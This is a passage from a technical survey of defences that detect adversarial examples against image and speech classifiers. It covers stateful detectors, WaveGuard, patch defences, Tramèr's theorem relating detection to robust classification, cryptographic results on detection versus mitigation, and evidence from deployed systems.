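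Lee and colleagues ran OARS against the first phase alone, on 20 images from each dataset, and no attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. To look unrelated, the queries needed random changes of up to about 14 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and 18 on ImageNet, roughly twice as much as against Blacklight. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that OARS does produce adversarial examples, but only with "a substantial amount of noise", which is inconsistent with the result that no attack succeeded. Neither passage describes how visible the noise would be in a finished adversarial image.

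This is a fairly weak test:

- With no successes in 20 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%.
- OARS reached at most 55% against Blacklight in these experiments, and 0% on CIFAR-10, far below the rates that Feng reported. The version that Lee and colleagues ran may not have been very strong.
- The random rounding misled OARS into choosing too little noise. An attacker who knew about the randomness could repeat each probe and average the results, as with randomised squeezing.
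- The system raises an alarm only if *both* phases do, so an attacker needs to evade just one. Nobody tried to evade the second, perhaps by shuffling queries or adding decoys to break up the correlation.

No outside group appears to have attacked this detector in its first six months. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes another stateful detector, which links each query to the most similar earlier one and looks for signs of an attack in the resulting graph. Its designers also tested it against OARS and found it robust.

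### Feature squeezing for speech

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) applied the principle of feature squeezing to speech recognition. The system transcribes a recording, transforms the sound, transcribes it again and compares the two texts. It scores the difference as the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. In one example, an attack made the recogniser transcribe a harmless sentence as "browse to evil dot com". After rounding, the transcript was almost the original sentence again, so the score was high.

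They tried five transforms. Three are simple: rounding each sound sample to 6 bits, lowering the sampling rate and raising it again, and turning down very high and very low frequencies. The other two rebuild the sound from a compact description of speech:

- *Mel inversion* keeps the strength of 80 frequency bands, spaced roughly as people hear pitch, and estimates a new waveform from them.
- *Linear predictive coding* (LPC) describes each 25-millisecond slice by a filter that imitates the vocal tract, then passes random noise through that filter.

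All five did well against four static attacks, with ROC-AUC values between 0.91 and 1.00. For the adaptive test, Hussain and colleagues looked for a change δ to a recording x that would produce a chosen phrase τ both before and after the transform g:

minimise c · ‖δ‖₂² + ℓ(x + δ, τ) + ℓ(g(x + δ), τ), with no sample changed by more than a set limit

Here ℓ measures how far the transcript is from τ. The attacker knew everything, including the random seed used for LPC. Computing gradients as if the transform did nothing worked against rounding and filtering but not against LPC or Mel inversion, so Hussain and colleagues wrote differentiable versions of those two. The table gives the results for 100 recordings, with sample values up to 32,768.

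| Transform | Average largest change | Loudness relative to the speech | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81 | −45 dB | – |
| Filtering | 92 | −44 dB | 0.45 |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 215 | −37 dB | 0.11 |
| Lower sampling rate | 342 | −33 dB | 0.31 |
| LPC | 500 | −29 dB | 0.94 |
| LPC | 1,000 | −24 dB | 0.77 |
| LPC | 2,167 | −17 dB | 0.21 |
| Mel inversion | 500 | −29 dB | 0.97 |
| Mel inversion | 1,000 | −24 dB | 0.92 |
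| Mel inversion | 2,461 | −15 dB | 0.48 |

The background noise of a quiet room is about 31 dB quieter than a person talking. The attack broke the three simple transforms with noise quieter than that, but needed clearly audible noise to break the other two. Rounding failed for speech, as it had for colour photographs. Hussain and colleagues argued that speech is harder to attack because the attacker has to control a whole sequence of characters, not a single label.

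That argument applies to attackers who want a particular phrase. An attacker who only wants the transcript to be wrong has an easier task, and the score can miss the attack because a small change in the text gives a low score. If an attack changes "turn the alarm on" to "turn the alarm off", the two texts differ by 2 edits in 18 characters, so the score is only 0.11 even if the transform restores the original perfectly. Feature squeezing has the same weakness on images.

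Within a year, *Catch Me If You Can* (Wu and Rajan, 2021) reported that WaveGuard did barely better than chance against a static attack, with a ROC-AUC between 0.52 and 0.56. The attack alters sounds that people can't hear because louder ones mask them, and it aims for no particular text. WaveGuard scored only 0.67 against a targeted attack on which Hussain and colleagues had measured 0.99 to 1.00. The choice of target text probably explains much of that drop. Wu and Rajan used the garbled transcripts from their own attack as targets, and these were presumably closer to the original sentences than the unrelated commands Hussain and colleagues had used.

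In later work on speech, *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) found that Mel inversion and changing the sampling rate were the most effective of WaveGuard's transforms against a static attack on speaker identification. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) reports that noise reduction cut the success of attacks recorded on a phone to 0%, but 70% of attacks sent as digital files still worked. The paper warns that an attacker who knew about such defences could design attacks to evade them.

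*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) is more directly relevant to Mel and LPC, the two WaveGuard transforms that withstood informed attacks. The argument for them is that they discard everything but the speech, so an attacker would have to alter the speech itself. The 2026 attack does roughly that by changing a model's internal representation of the speech and synthesising new audio from it. Of the attacks compared, it transferred best between versions of the Whisper speech recogniser protected by adversarial training or input transforms. None of these later tests optimised an attack against WaveGuard's Mel or LPC version.

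### An outside test of patch defences

In every case above, the only adaptive test a new detector survived was run by its own designers. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) independently checked defences against a related attack, the adversarial patch. This is a small printed pattern with no limit on its colours. In this study, it hides the person wearing it from software that finds people in images. Most of the defences locate the patch and blank it out.

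Zheng and colleagues tested eleven defences with 94 types of patch on eleven person-finding models. They measured average precision, which is higher when a model finds more people with fewer mistakes. Without a defence, it averaged 31. They then tried adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence. An adaptive attack easily bypassed SAC, which uses a network trained to mark patch pixels. PAD, which looks for regions that don't fit their surroundings, largely withstood adaptive attack.

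The static results were a poor guide to how well the defences resisted adaptive attacks. NutNet had the best static average (77), but adaptive attacks hurt it more than they hurt DIFFender, which had the worst (56). Zmask and Jedi, which had the next-lowest static averages, also resisted adaptive attacks fairly well. Low static scores have less room to fall, so this isn't quite a reversal of the ranking.

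Zheng and colleagues gave two kinds of reason why some defences held, and the first is much stronger. Zmask detects unusually strong activity inside the network and Jedi detects unusually dense detail in the image, and a patch that avoids these signs becomes worse at hiding people. The second is that PAD relies on a large segmentation model whose gradients are hard to use, and DIFFender on a model with built-in randomness, but attackers have overcome both obstacles in other defences. PAD also takes about 32 seconds per image, and in photographs of printed patches it did worse than many rivals because it often mistook people for patches.

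### Which results still stand

A designer's own adaptive attack is most informative when it works. The 95% bypass rates for the verifier and the three broken WaveGuard transforms need no outside confirmation, because designers have no motive to exaggerate the weakness of their own systems. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because the designer has little reason to look for a better one. If the detector was adversarially trained, the test may also use the same attack the detector was trained to recognise.

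Outsiders try different attacks from a detector's designers and benefit when those attacks succeed. Wu and Rajan found WaveGuard's weakness by dropping the assumption that an attacker wants to produce a particular phrase. An outsider's failure to break a detector is also better evidence of robustness than a designer's failure, though the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the outsider tried. Zheng and colleagues covered many defences at once, so they had less time for each than someone determined to break PAD would have.

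| Detector | Public since | Outside tests | Result that still stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | 2022 | broken in 2023 and twice in 2026 | none against informed attackers |
| WaveGuard, Mel and LPC | March 2021 | static only | resists chosen phrases until the noise is clearly audible |
| RADAR | 2024 | unclear | near-zero attack success, with signs of a weak attack |
| PAD (patches) | 2024 | one adaptive test, 2025 | largely held |
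| Two-phase stateful detector | June 2026 | none found | no OARS success on 40 images, first phase only |
| Verifier | November 2026 | none found | rejects 43% to 49% of targeted PGD attacks at 8/255 |

WaveGuard's result has stood the longest, at more than five and a half years, but this is weak evidence of robustness unless capable people have tried to break it. Of the results that still stand, only PAD's is known to have survived an adaptive attack by outsiders, and that attack may have failed because the gradients were hard to use.

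## Mathematical results on detection

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that any detector that withstands changes of size ε can be used to build a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2. With unlimited computing time, detection is therefore not much easier than classifying adversarial examples correctly, although researchers turned to it because it looked easier. The classifier would take far too long to run in practice, so the theorem is useful mainly for testing whether claims about a detector are believable.

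### Turning a detector into a classifier

The theorem treats a classifier and its detector as one function f, which returns either a class or a rejection. For an image x with correct label y, f is robust if it meets two conditions:

- it labels x itself as y;
- for every image within distance ε of x, it returns y or rejects.

Rejecting the clean image counts as a failure, so a detector that rejects everything is not robust. The share of images on which f is robust is its robust accuracy with detection.

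Tramèr builds a classifier g that always gives an answer. For an image z, it works as follows:

1. Run f on z. If f returns a label, return that label.
2. If f rejects z, search all the images within ε/2 of z for one that f accepts, and return its label.
3. If there is no such image, return a random class.

Suppose that f is robust on x and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to get z. If f accepts z, the label is right, because z is within ε of x. If f rejects z, the search is certain to find something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of z and f accepts x. But it may find a different image, w, first. The triangle inequality limits how far w can be from x:

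d(x, w) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, w) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So w also lies in the region where f never returns a wrong label. Since f accepts w, it must label w as y, and g therefore classifies z correctly. This means that g's robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as f's robust accuracy with detection at ε. On clean images, g is at least as accurate as f, because it copies every label that f returns.

The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits either 00000 or 11111 and noise flips some of the digits. The receiver can detect up to four flips, because it takes five to turn one valid message into the other, but can correct only up to two. If 00000 becomes 11000, the nearest valid message is still 00000, but a third flip would make 11111 nearer. Clean images correspond to the valid messages, and the attacker's change corresponds to the noise.

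Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be used to build a detector that is robust at ε. The detector searches within ε/2 of its input for an image that the classifier labels differently, and rejects the input if it finds one. Suppose the classifier gives the correct label y to every image within ε/2 of x, and the detector accepts an image z within ε of x. Then every image within ε/2 of z has the same label as z. The point halfway between x and z is within ε/2 of both, so its label is y, and z must have the label y too.

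Tramèr states the converse for any metric, but this step needs a point halfway between two images. The L2 and L-infinity norms always provide one, but some other metrics do not, such as one that puts any two different images exactly 1 apart. Under that metric, every classifier is trivially robust at distance ½, yet no detector can be robust at distance 1 on images of two different classes, because each image is within distance 1 of the other.

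Unlike the main theorem, the converse also involves a loss of accuracy on clean images. The detector rejects clean images near a boundary between classes, so its clean accuracy may be no higher than the classifier's accuracy under attack.

### How much the slow search matters

For a CIFAR-10 detector that is robust at 8/255, the search in the second step covers changes of up to 4/255. Each of the image's 3,072 colour values can take up to nine levels, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ candidate images. A gradient search would be faster, but it might miss the only image that f accepts, which would break the guarantee.

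The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that fast, robust detectors exist while fast, robust classifiers do not. Tramèr doubts that computing time makes much difference. Schmidt and co-workers proved in 2018 that, for one artificial classification task, a more robust classifier needs more training data however much computation is available. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 also already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but this robustness doesn't carry over to new images, and it isn't obvious how more computation would fix that. The slow classifier also uses its extra computation only after training, when an image arrives, so it has less to gain than a classifier with unlimited training time.

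These reasons for doubt do not amount to a proof. Other researchers have constructed artificial data on which robust classification is computationally infeasible. Tramèr thinks photographs are unlikely to be like this, because human vision handles small changes to them easily.

The factor of two also helps a defender. Tramèr measured the accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 classifier of 2021 as 59% under changes of up to 10/255 and 44% at 13/255. If the 59% is right, a slow detector built from this classifier would have a robust accuracy with detection of at least 59% at 20/255. Without the option to reject inputs, the classifier's accuracy at that distance could be at most 44%.

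The proof also needs a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and adversarial patches have no obvious one. Their size is usually the number of pixels in one connected area, but adding two small patches in different corners does not produce one patch of twice the size. The theorem therefore does not cover the patch defences that Zheng and colleagues tested, or photo filters such as those of Baia and colleagues, whose changes were not limited in any norm.

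### Checking published claims

The theorem lets a reader compare a new detector with existing robust classifiers. For example, Miller and co-workers reported a CIFAR-10 detector that is robust on 75% of images at distance 2.9. This implies that there is a slow classifier that is right on 75% of images at distance 1.45. The best known classifier is right on only 30%, so either the detector implies a breakthrough in robust classification or the claim is wrong.

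Tramèr applied this check to 13 published detectors at first and to 14 in a longer version of the paper. In 12 of the 14 cases, the implied classifier was better than the best one known. Most designers had not reported robust accuracy with detection, so he calculated a lower limit from the figures they did report:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − classification error − false positive rate − miss rate

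This formula can count the same image twice, for example if the classifier mislabels a clean image and the detector also flags it. The true figure may therefore be higher.

The table gives seven of the results, for detectors that have come up in earlier sections.

| Detector | Dataset | Distance | Implied accuracy | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class (Grosse) | MNIST | L-infinity 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
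| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Stability under noise (Roth) | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| PCA (Hendrycks and Gimpel) | ImageNet | L-infinity 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Noise and gradient steps (Yu) | ImageNet | L-infinity 26/255 | 7% | 5% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |

Most of these designers tested only static attacks. Tramèr treated their miss rates as estimates of the worst case, which favours the detectors and explains why so many results look too good. The check also revealed doubtful adaptive tests. Raghuram and co-workers had reported that an MNIST detector withstood adaptive attacks with L2 changes of up to 8.9. But that is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could substitute the other digit.

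Failing the check by a wide margin is strong evidence that the tests were too weak, but a narrow failure, such as 7% against 5%, could come from small errors in either figure. Passing the check shows very little. Roth's detector passed because its claimed performance was below what the best classifier could achieve, yet Tramèr and colleagues reduced its detection rate to 0% in 2020.

### The entry for feature squeezing

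The 67% for feature squeezing is hard to reproduce. Xu and colleagues reported that their ImageNet classifier had a top-1 accuracy of 68.36% (the right label was its first choice) and a top-5 accuracy of 88.25% (the right label was among its first five choices). The detector had a false positive rate of 8.33%, and its miss rate depends on which attacks one includes. The following calculation puts these figures into Tramèr's formula and does not appear in either paper.

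| Misses counted | With top-1 accuracy | With top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All nine attacks (14.1%) | 46% | 66% |
| Average of the three L2 attacks (10.0%) | 50% | 70% |
| DeepFool, the L2 attack it missed most often (21.4%) | 39% | 58% |

The closest of these to 67% is 66%, which suggests that Tramèr used top-5 accuracy, possibly with slightly different inputs. Subtracting only DeepFool's misses from the top-5 accuracy, and ignoring false positives, gives 67%, but this could be a coincidence. The published figures are not enough to determine which calculation Tramèr used.

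The choice matters because the 54% for the best classifier is presumably a top-1 figure, as is usual in work on robust classifiers. If so, a top-5 figure for feature squeezing cannot be compared with it. All three top-1 figures are below 54%, and with any of them feature squeezing would pass the check and 11 of the 14 detectors would fail.

However, the formula is particularly pessimistic here because Xu and colleagues attacked only images that the classifier had labelled correctly. The 14.1% miss rate should therefore apply to those 68.36% of images, not to all images. That leaves 58.7%, from which false positives remove between 0 and 8.3 points. The implied top-1 accuracy is then between 50% and 59%, about level with the best classifier.

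The choice of norm also matters, because an L2 limit of 1.0 excludes FGSM and BIM, the two attacks that the detector missed most often. Their average L2 changes on ImageNet were 3.0 and 1.4. In the L-infinity norm, FGSM's changes were only about 2/255, and it got past both the classifier and the detector on about 56% of the images it attacked. Feature squeezing's robust accuracy with detection at 2/255 could therefore be at most about 30%, even before counting false positives. The best classifier at half that distance reached 55%. The miss rate comes from only about 50 images, but the gap is too wide to be chance. So even against one simple static attack, feature squeezing did worse than the theorem would lead one to expect of a good detector.

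### Detectors with proved guarantees

Attacks can only give an upper limit on robust accuracy, so the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison may be less robust than it appears. Certified defences avoid this problem by proving, for individual images, that no change within a given limit can alter the label. A common method calculates the range of possible values at each layer. If a pixel can lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and the next layer multiplies it by 2, its contribution lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Repeating this through the network gives a range for each logit. If the lowest possible logit of the right class is above the highest possible logit of every other class, no allowed change can alter the label. The calculated ranges tend to be wider than the true ones, so the method fails to certify some images that are robust.

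On CIFAR-10, a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and co-workers (2021) had a proved robust accuracy with detection of 37% for changes of up to 8/255. A certified classifier by Zhang and co-workers (2020) had a proved robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255. With both limits doubled, the detector reached 32% at 16/255 and the classifier 33% at 8/255. In each comparison the two accuracies are within two percentage points, as one would expect from the theorem if speed made no difference.

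Tramèr warned against reading too much into this. Unlimited computation would plausibly help a great deal with certification, because one could in principle check every image within the limit. It would therefore not be surprising if a slow certified classifier were much better than the fast ones, and the close match may be partly due to luck.

A certified classifier can serve as a fast detector, by the same argument as in the converse. It rejects any image whose label it cannot certify for all changes of up to 4/255. For the classifier by Zhang and co-workers, this gives the same 39% at 8/255, slightly more than the purpose-built detector. But the classifier would then return the right label for only 39% of clean images. Even for changes too small for most people to notice, proved guarantees for colour images were well below the detection rates of 85% and more that designers reported from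 static tests.

### When rounding provably helps

Tramèr's theorem applies to all detectors, so it can't explain why the rounding squeezer does so much better on MNIST than on colour photographs. Chen and colleagues explained this difference mathematically, but only for rounding without the detector.

A squeezer can be described as a list of allowed colours, called codewords, with each pixel going to the nearest one. The codewords must be far enough apart that an attack cannot push a pixel from one to another, but they must also represent the images well enough for a classifier to remain accurate. These requirements conflict on complicated images, because an accurate picture needs many codewords, which then have to be close together.

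To find out when both are possible, Chen and colleagues used a simplified model of an image. Each pixel starts as one of a few true colours, which are all at least Γ apart, and natural variation then moves it by at most Γ/8. The defender's codewords may be slightly off, by at most ν. If an attacker moves a pixel by up to ε, it ends up at most Γ/8 + ε + ν from the right codeword. Rounding returns it to that codeword as long as this distance is less than half the gap:

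Γ/8 + ε + ν < Γ/2, or ε < 3Γ/8 − ν

When this holds for every pixel, the rounded image is the same with or without the attack, so the attack has no effect. Chen and colleagues concluded that if the classifier can tolerate the error of ν in the codewords, it can tolerate attacks of up to 5ν once the squeezer is added. For example, if Γ is 1 and ν is 1/16, the condition above gives 5/16.

On MNIST, the codewords are black and white, so Γ is 1 and ν is close to 0. Any pixel within 0.125 of black or white can withstand a change of up to 0.375, more than the usual limit of 0.3. Only the grey pixels at the edges of pen strokes break the assumption. On a colour photograph at 5 bits, the levels are 0.032 apart and pixel values fall anywhere between them, so many pixels are much further than Γ/8 from a level and the guarantee does not apply. Even if the pixels clustered tightly, they could withstand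 a change of only 3Γ/8, or about 3 of the 255 steps in an image file.

The adaptive attacks that Chen and colleagues ran on ordinary classifiers show the conflict between the two requirements. The attacks could change images by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Levels per colour | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 256 (no rounding) | 99.2% | 0.0% |
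| MNIST | 2 | 98.8% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 (no rounding) | 95.0% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 94.4% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 83.7% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 38.3% | 18.1% |

The row with 32 levels is the 5-bit setting in the feature-squeezing detectors for colour images. This setting raised accuracy under attack by 0.3 percentage points. Coarser rounding raised it more but made the classifier far less accurate on clean images.

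Evenly spaced levels can be a poor choice for a particular dataset. Chen and colleagues give an example in which each image is a single pixel, with one class near 0.6 and the other near 1. Rounding to 0 or 1 turns both classes white, whereas codewords at 0.6 and 1 would keep them distinct. They tried choosing codewords to suit each dataset, either by picking the most common colours that were not too close together or by using a standard clustering method. This gave existing CIFAR-10 classifiers little protection. With 300 colours chosen by the first method, accuracy under attack was 7.6%. With 50 colours it was 12.5%, but accuracy on clean images fell to 67.7%.

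Retraining the classifier on the rounded images worked better. With 50 colours, accuracy under attack rose from 4.2% to 37.1%, and clean accuracy was 89.7%. Adversarial training without rounding still did better, with 45.5% accuracy against changes four times as large.

The theory gives conditions under which rounding works, but it does not prove that rounding always fails when they are not met. The evidence against rounding on colour images comes from the experiments. Chen and colleagues suggested that the same reasoning extends to squeezers that work on patches of pixels. Patches of a photograph are probably no more clearly separated into groups than single pixels are, which would count against non-local means.

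All of these lists are fixed across a dataset. Feng, Feng and Prakash (2020), in *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness*, proved that on some datasets, choosing a new list for each image gives stronger guarantees than any fixed list. This makes sense if each image has only a few distinct colours that differ between images, because a fixed list would need codewords for all the colours, and those codewords would be close together.

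Feng and colleagues' defence, Essential Features, first blurs the image to move altered pixels back towards their original values, then chooses a list of colours from it. They reported that it withstood adaptive attacks on a wider range of datasets than fixed colour lists had, in both the L2 and L-infinity norms. But the defender chooses the colours from an image the attacker has already altered, so the attacker can try to influence the list as well as the pixels.

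### Attackers with limited computing power

Tramèr's definition of robustness counts every adversarial example that exists, even if no one could find it. Cryptographers usually use a weaker standard, calling a code secure if breaking it would take an infeasible amount of computation. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) applies this standard to adversarial examples and compares two kinds of defence.

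Both begin in the same way. A trainer produces a model and gives it to the attacker, but may keep some private information for the defender. The attacker then submits a batch of inputs, which do not have to resemble any clean input. What happens next depends on the defence:

- In *defence by detection*, the defender decides whether to flag the batch. The defence succeeds if the model's answers are nearly all correct or the defender flags the batch.
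- In *defence by mitigation*, the defender also gives new answers. The defence succeeds if these new answers are nearly all correct or the defender flags the batch.

In both cases, the model must be accurate on ordinary inputs, and the defender must flag ordinary batches only rarely. Every party must finish in polynomial time, which roughly means that the amount of computation must not grow too quickly as the problem gets larger. Gluch and Goldwasser also limit how many examples of the task each party may see.

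For classification tasks, where each input has one right answer, Gluch and Goldwasser proved that a defence by detection can be turned into a defence by mitigation, and vice versa. To turn detection into mitigation, the defender simply returns the model's own answers together with the detector's flag. In the other direction, the detector runs the mitigating defender and flags the batch if the defender's answers differ too often from the model's.

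Suppose the batch has 1,000 inputs and the permitted error rate is 1%. On an ordinary batch, the model and the defender will each make at most about 20 mistakes. They will therefore disagree at most about 40 times, so the detector flags any batch with more than 40 disagreements. If an attacker makes the model wrong on more than 70 inputs without exceeding that limit, the defender must give the same wrong answer as the model on more than 30 of them. That would mean the mitigation had failed, which is unlikely by assumption.

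Feature squeezing makes the same kind of comparison, with the prediction on the squeezed copy as the second answer. The proof shows that such a comparison needs a second answer that stays correct under attack. The prediction on the squeezed copy is not reliably correct under adaptive attacks.

Gluch and Goldwasser point out that their conversion is fast, unlike Tramèr's, and needs no limit on the size of the change. But it achieves less, because their mitigating defender may still flag an input it can't handle, whereas Tramèr's classifier must always answer. Most of the difficulty in Tramèr's proof comes from replacing rejections with correct labels, a step their conversion doesn't need.

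An earlier positive result, described by Goldwasser and co-workers in 2020, uses nearly the same definition of detection. Their defence works against arbitrary inputs if the system may decline to answer and the family of possible classifiers has a bounded VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family is. Deep networks are so flexible that guarantees based on VC dimension are usually too weak to be informative.

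In generation tasks, comparing answers no longer works, because an input can have many correct answers and two good ones may be completely different. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed such a task and proved that mitigation is possible for it but detection is not.

In this task, every question has a difficulty level k, and a correct answer is itself a question of level k + √k or higher, with the square root rounded down. Producing a question of level k requires k different digital signatures, and new signatures come only from the training examples. A model trained on K examples can therefore answer questions only up to about level K.

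An attacker who has seen only a handful of training examples can find a question that is too hard by feeding the model its own answers. With K = 100, starting from level 1, the levels go 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 13 and so on. After 21 answers, the attacker has a question of level 97, which needs an answer of level 106, and the model doesn't have enough signatures to produce one.

Half of all ordinary questions are encrypted in a way that lets the model compute an answer without decrypting them. The attacker encrypts the hard question too, so a detector cannot tell it from an ordinary encrypted one and could catch it only by flagging many ordinary questions. A mitigating defender collects about 2√K more signatures (20 in this example) and can then answer questions that need up to level 120, without having to recognise the attack.

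The full construction is more complicated, because a trainer might hide a model that answers encrypted questions better than plain ones. Gluch and Goldwasser therefore supplied some decryption keys with the examples, so that the attacker can check the model's answers to encrypted questions. The proof assumes that three cryptographic tools exist: strongly unforgeable signatures, short proofs that reveal nothing beyond the fact they establish, and a form of encryption that allows computation on encrypted data and ties each key to an identity.

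The task is artificial, and no practical generative model works like this. The result rules out a general proof that detection is possible whenever mitigation is, but it doesn't show that detection fails for any real system. It also doesn't apply to feature squeezing for image classifiers, where each image has one correct label and detection and mitigation are equivalent.

Gluch and Goldwasser also connect their result to transferability. Under their definitions, mitigation is impossible exactly when some attack transfers from every model trained on K examples to every model trained on slightly more. Their artificial task refutes the conjecture that any task with an adversarial attack also has one that transfers, provided the attack must transfer to models trained on about √K more examples. The attack does transfer to other models trained on K examples, so the conjecture remains open for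 models with equal resources.

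## Evidence from deployed systems

The adaptive attacks that defeat feature squeezing mostly assume an attacker who knows the classifier's weights and the squeezers' settings. Someone attacking a deployed system usually knows much less. Carlini (2021) noted in a talk that such an attacker may have a limited number of queries and may not know the network's architecture or how the system preprocesses images. If real attackers seldom overcome these limits, a detector that fails in the laboratory could still be useful.

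### Squeezing in available software

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free library of attacks and defences, includes bit-depth reduction as FeatureSqueezing in its *art.defences.preprocessor* module. It passes only the squeezed image to the classifier, so there is no prediction on the original image to compare against and no detection score. Xu and colleagues advised against this arrangement. The default depth is 8 bits, which leaves an ordinary image file unchanged, so the defence has no effect unless the developer sets a lower depth.

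The toolbox's documentation includes a reminder that defences have limitations and links to a paper on them. The toolbox also makes the squeezer easy to attack, because by default it uses Athalye and colleagues' approximation to compute gradients through a preprocessor.

None of the studies of feature squeezing described so far reports results from a live system. Some companies may use it without saying so, but widespread use seems unlikely. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cited a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their machine-learning models.

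Official guidance gives little reason to start with a detector. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, states in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as building a defence. This matches Tramèr's theorem but omits its qualifications about distance and computing time. NIST considers three approaches more promising: adversarial training, formal verification, and certified methods such as randomised smoothing, which picks the most likely label when noise is added to the image. It adds that all three reduce accuracy or require more computation.

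### What secrecy is worth

In the 2017 tests, hiding a trained detector's parameters hardly hindered Carlini and Wagner's attacks. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026, first released November 2025) studied the effect of hiding only whether a model has a defence. Their attacker cannot query the target and must make adversarial examples on a substitute model, which may be defended or undefended.

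The experiments covered nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and used 181 models, 18 of them as stand-ins for the target. No colour value could change by more than 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on ImageNet. Attacks generally worked better when the stand-in matched the target. The table gives the target's error rate on ImageNet under VNI-FGSM, one of the stronger attacks.

| Attacker's stand-in | Undefended target | Defended target |
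|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 34.8% | 36.4% |

If the defender announces a defence, the attacker uses a defended stand-in model and causes an error rate of 36.4%. If the defender keeps its choice secret, its best strategy in this game is to use an undefended model at random 21.5% of the time. The attacker then can't be sure which stand-in to use and can expect an error rate of at most 36.1%, about a third of a percentage point lower than when the defence is announced.

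Transparency reduced robustness in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the reduction was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues concluded that transparency can do non-trivial damage to robustness, which seems to overstate such small differences.

Keeping the defence secret helps little here because an attacker can assume there is one. On CIFAR-10, VNI-FGSM with a defended stand-in model caused an error rate of about 30%, whether or not the target was defended. With an undefended stand-in, the error rate on defended targets was only 16%, compared with 12% without an attack. The attacker does not need a particularly robust stand-in either, because the robustness of the defended stand-ins did not predict how well their adversarial examples transferred.

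Fenaux and colleagues did not report separate results for detectors or vary what the attacker knew about a defence's settings, so their figures don't measure what a defender gains by hiding the choice of squeezers or the threshold. They suggested that secrecy would help more if the defender chose among several unrelated defences, but did not test this.

### Working out the preprocessing from queries

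An attacker who can submit images may be able to discover some of those settings. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) studies attackers who see only the system's label for each image. Most such attacks involve submitting many slightly different images near the boundary between two classes and watching for the label to change. If the system rounds, shrinks or compresses images first, many of them become identical before they reach the classifier, and the attacker learns nothing from the extra queries.

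The next table shows the average L2 change that the untargeted HopSkipJump attack needed on an ImageNet classifier. With no preprocessing, the average was 3.6.

| Preprocessing | Attack ignores it | Attack allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Shrinking from 1,024 to 224 pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |

Rounding nearly tripled the change that an uninformed attacker needed. An informed attacker applied the same rounding to the trial images, and so explored only changes that survive it. This removed the protection when the attacker would accept any wrong label, but some remained when the attacker wanted a particular one. With 4-bit rounding, the informed targeted attack needed a change of 39.3, compared with 32.2 without rounding and 63.7 when the attack ignored the rounding.

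To find out which preprocessing a system uses, Sitawarin and colleagues guess and check:

1. They search for two images that get different labels although they differ by only 1/255 in a single pixel. This takes about 40 queries. Almost any further disturbance will push both images to the same side of the boundary.
2. They guess a preprocessing step and alter both images in ways that this step would erase.
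3. If both labels stay the same over repeated trials, the guess is probably right. If the guess is wrong, at least one label is likely to change.

Researchers tested whether an attacker could identify a model's preprocessing by querying publicly available models on Hugging Face, using ten randomly chosen models per experiment. Identifying a crop took an average of 52 queries, JPEG compression took 70, and an arbitrary resizing took 632, or about 49 if the attacker tried only common sizes. The researchers gave no count for bit depth, but it should not take many more queries because there are only eight depths to try. An attacker needs to identify the preprocessing only once and can then use the result for every image.

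These results apply most directly to a system that classifies only the squeezed copy, as the toolbox's version does. The joint detector returns the original image's label, so rounding does not hide the effect of small changes from the attacker in the same way. The attacker can also learn something about the detector's threshold from each query it rejects. Nobody seems to have tested how many queries an attacker would need to reconstruct a joint detector this way.

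The number of queries an attack needs may be a bigger obstacle than the secret. In one of the tests by Sitawarin and colleagues, the attack kept finding smaller changes until about 10,000 queries per image. A service that limits queries, counts alarms or uses a stateful detector might stop the attacker well before then, but not one who transfers attacks from a stand-in model.

### What attackers have been seen to do

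Attackers who could learn enough to defeat a detector may not try to. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients.

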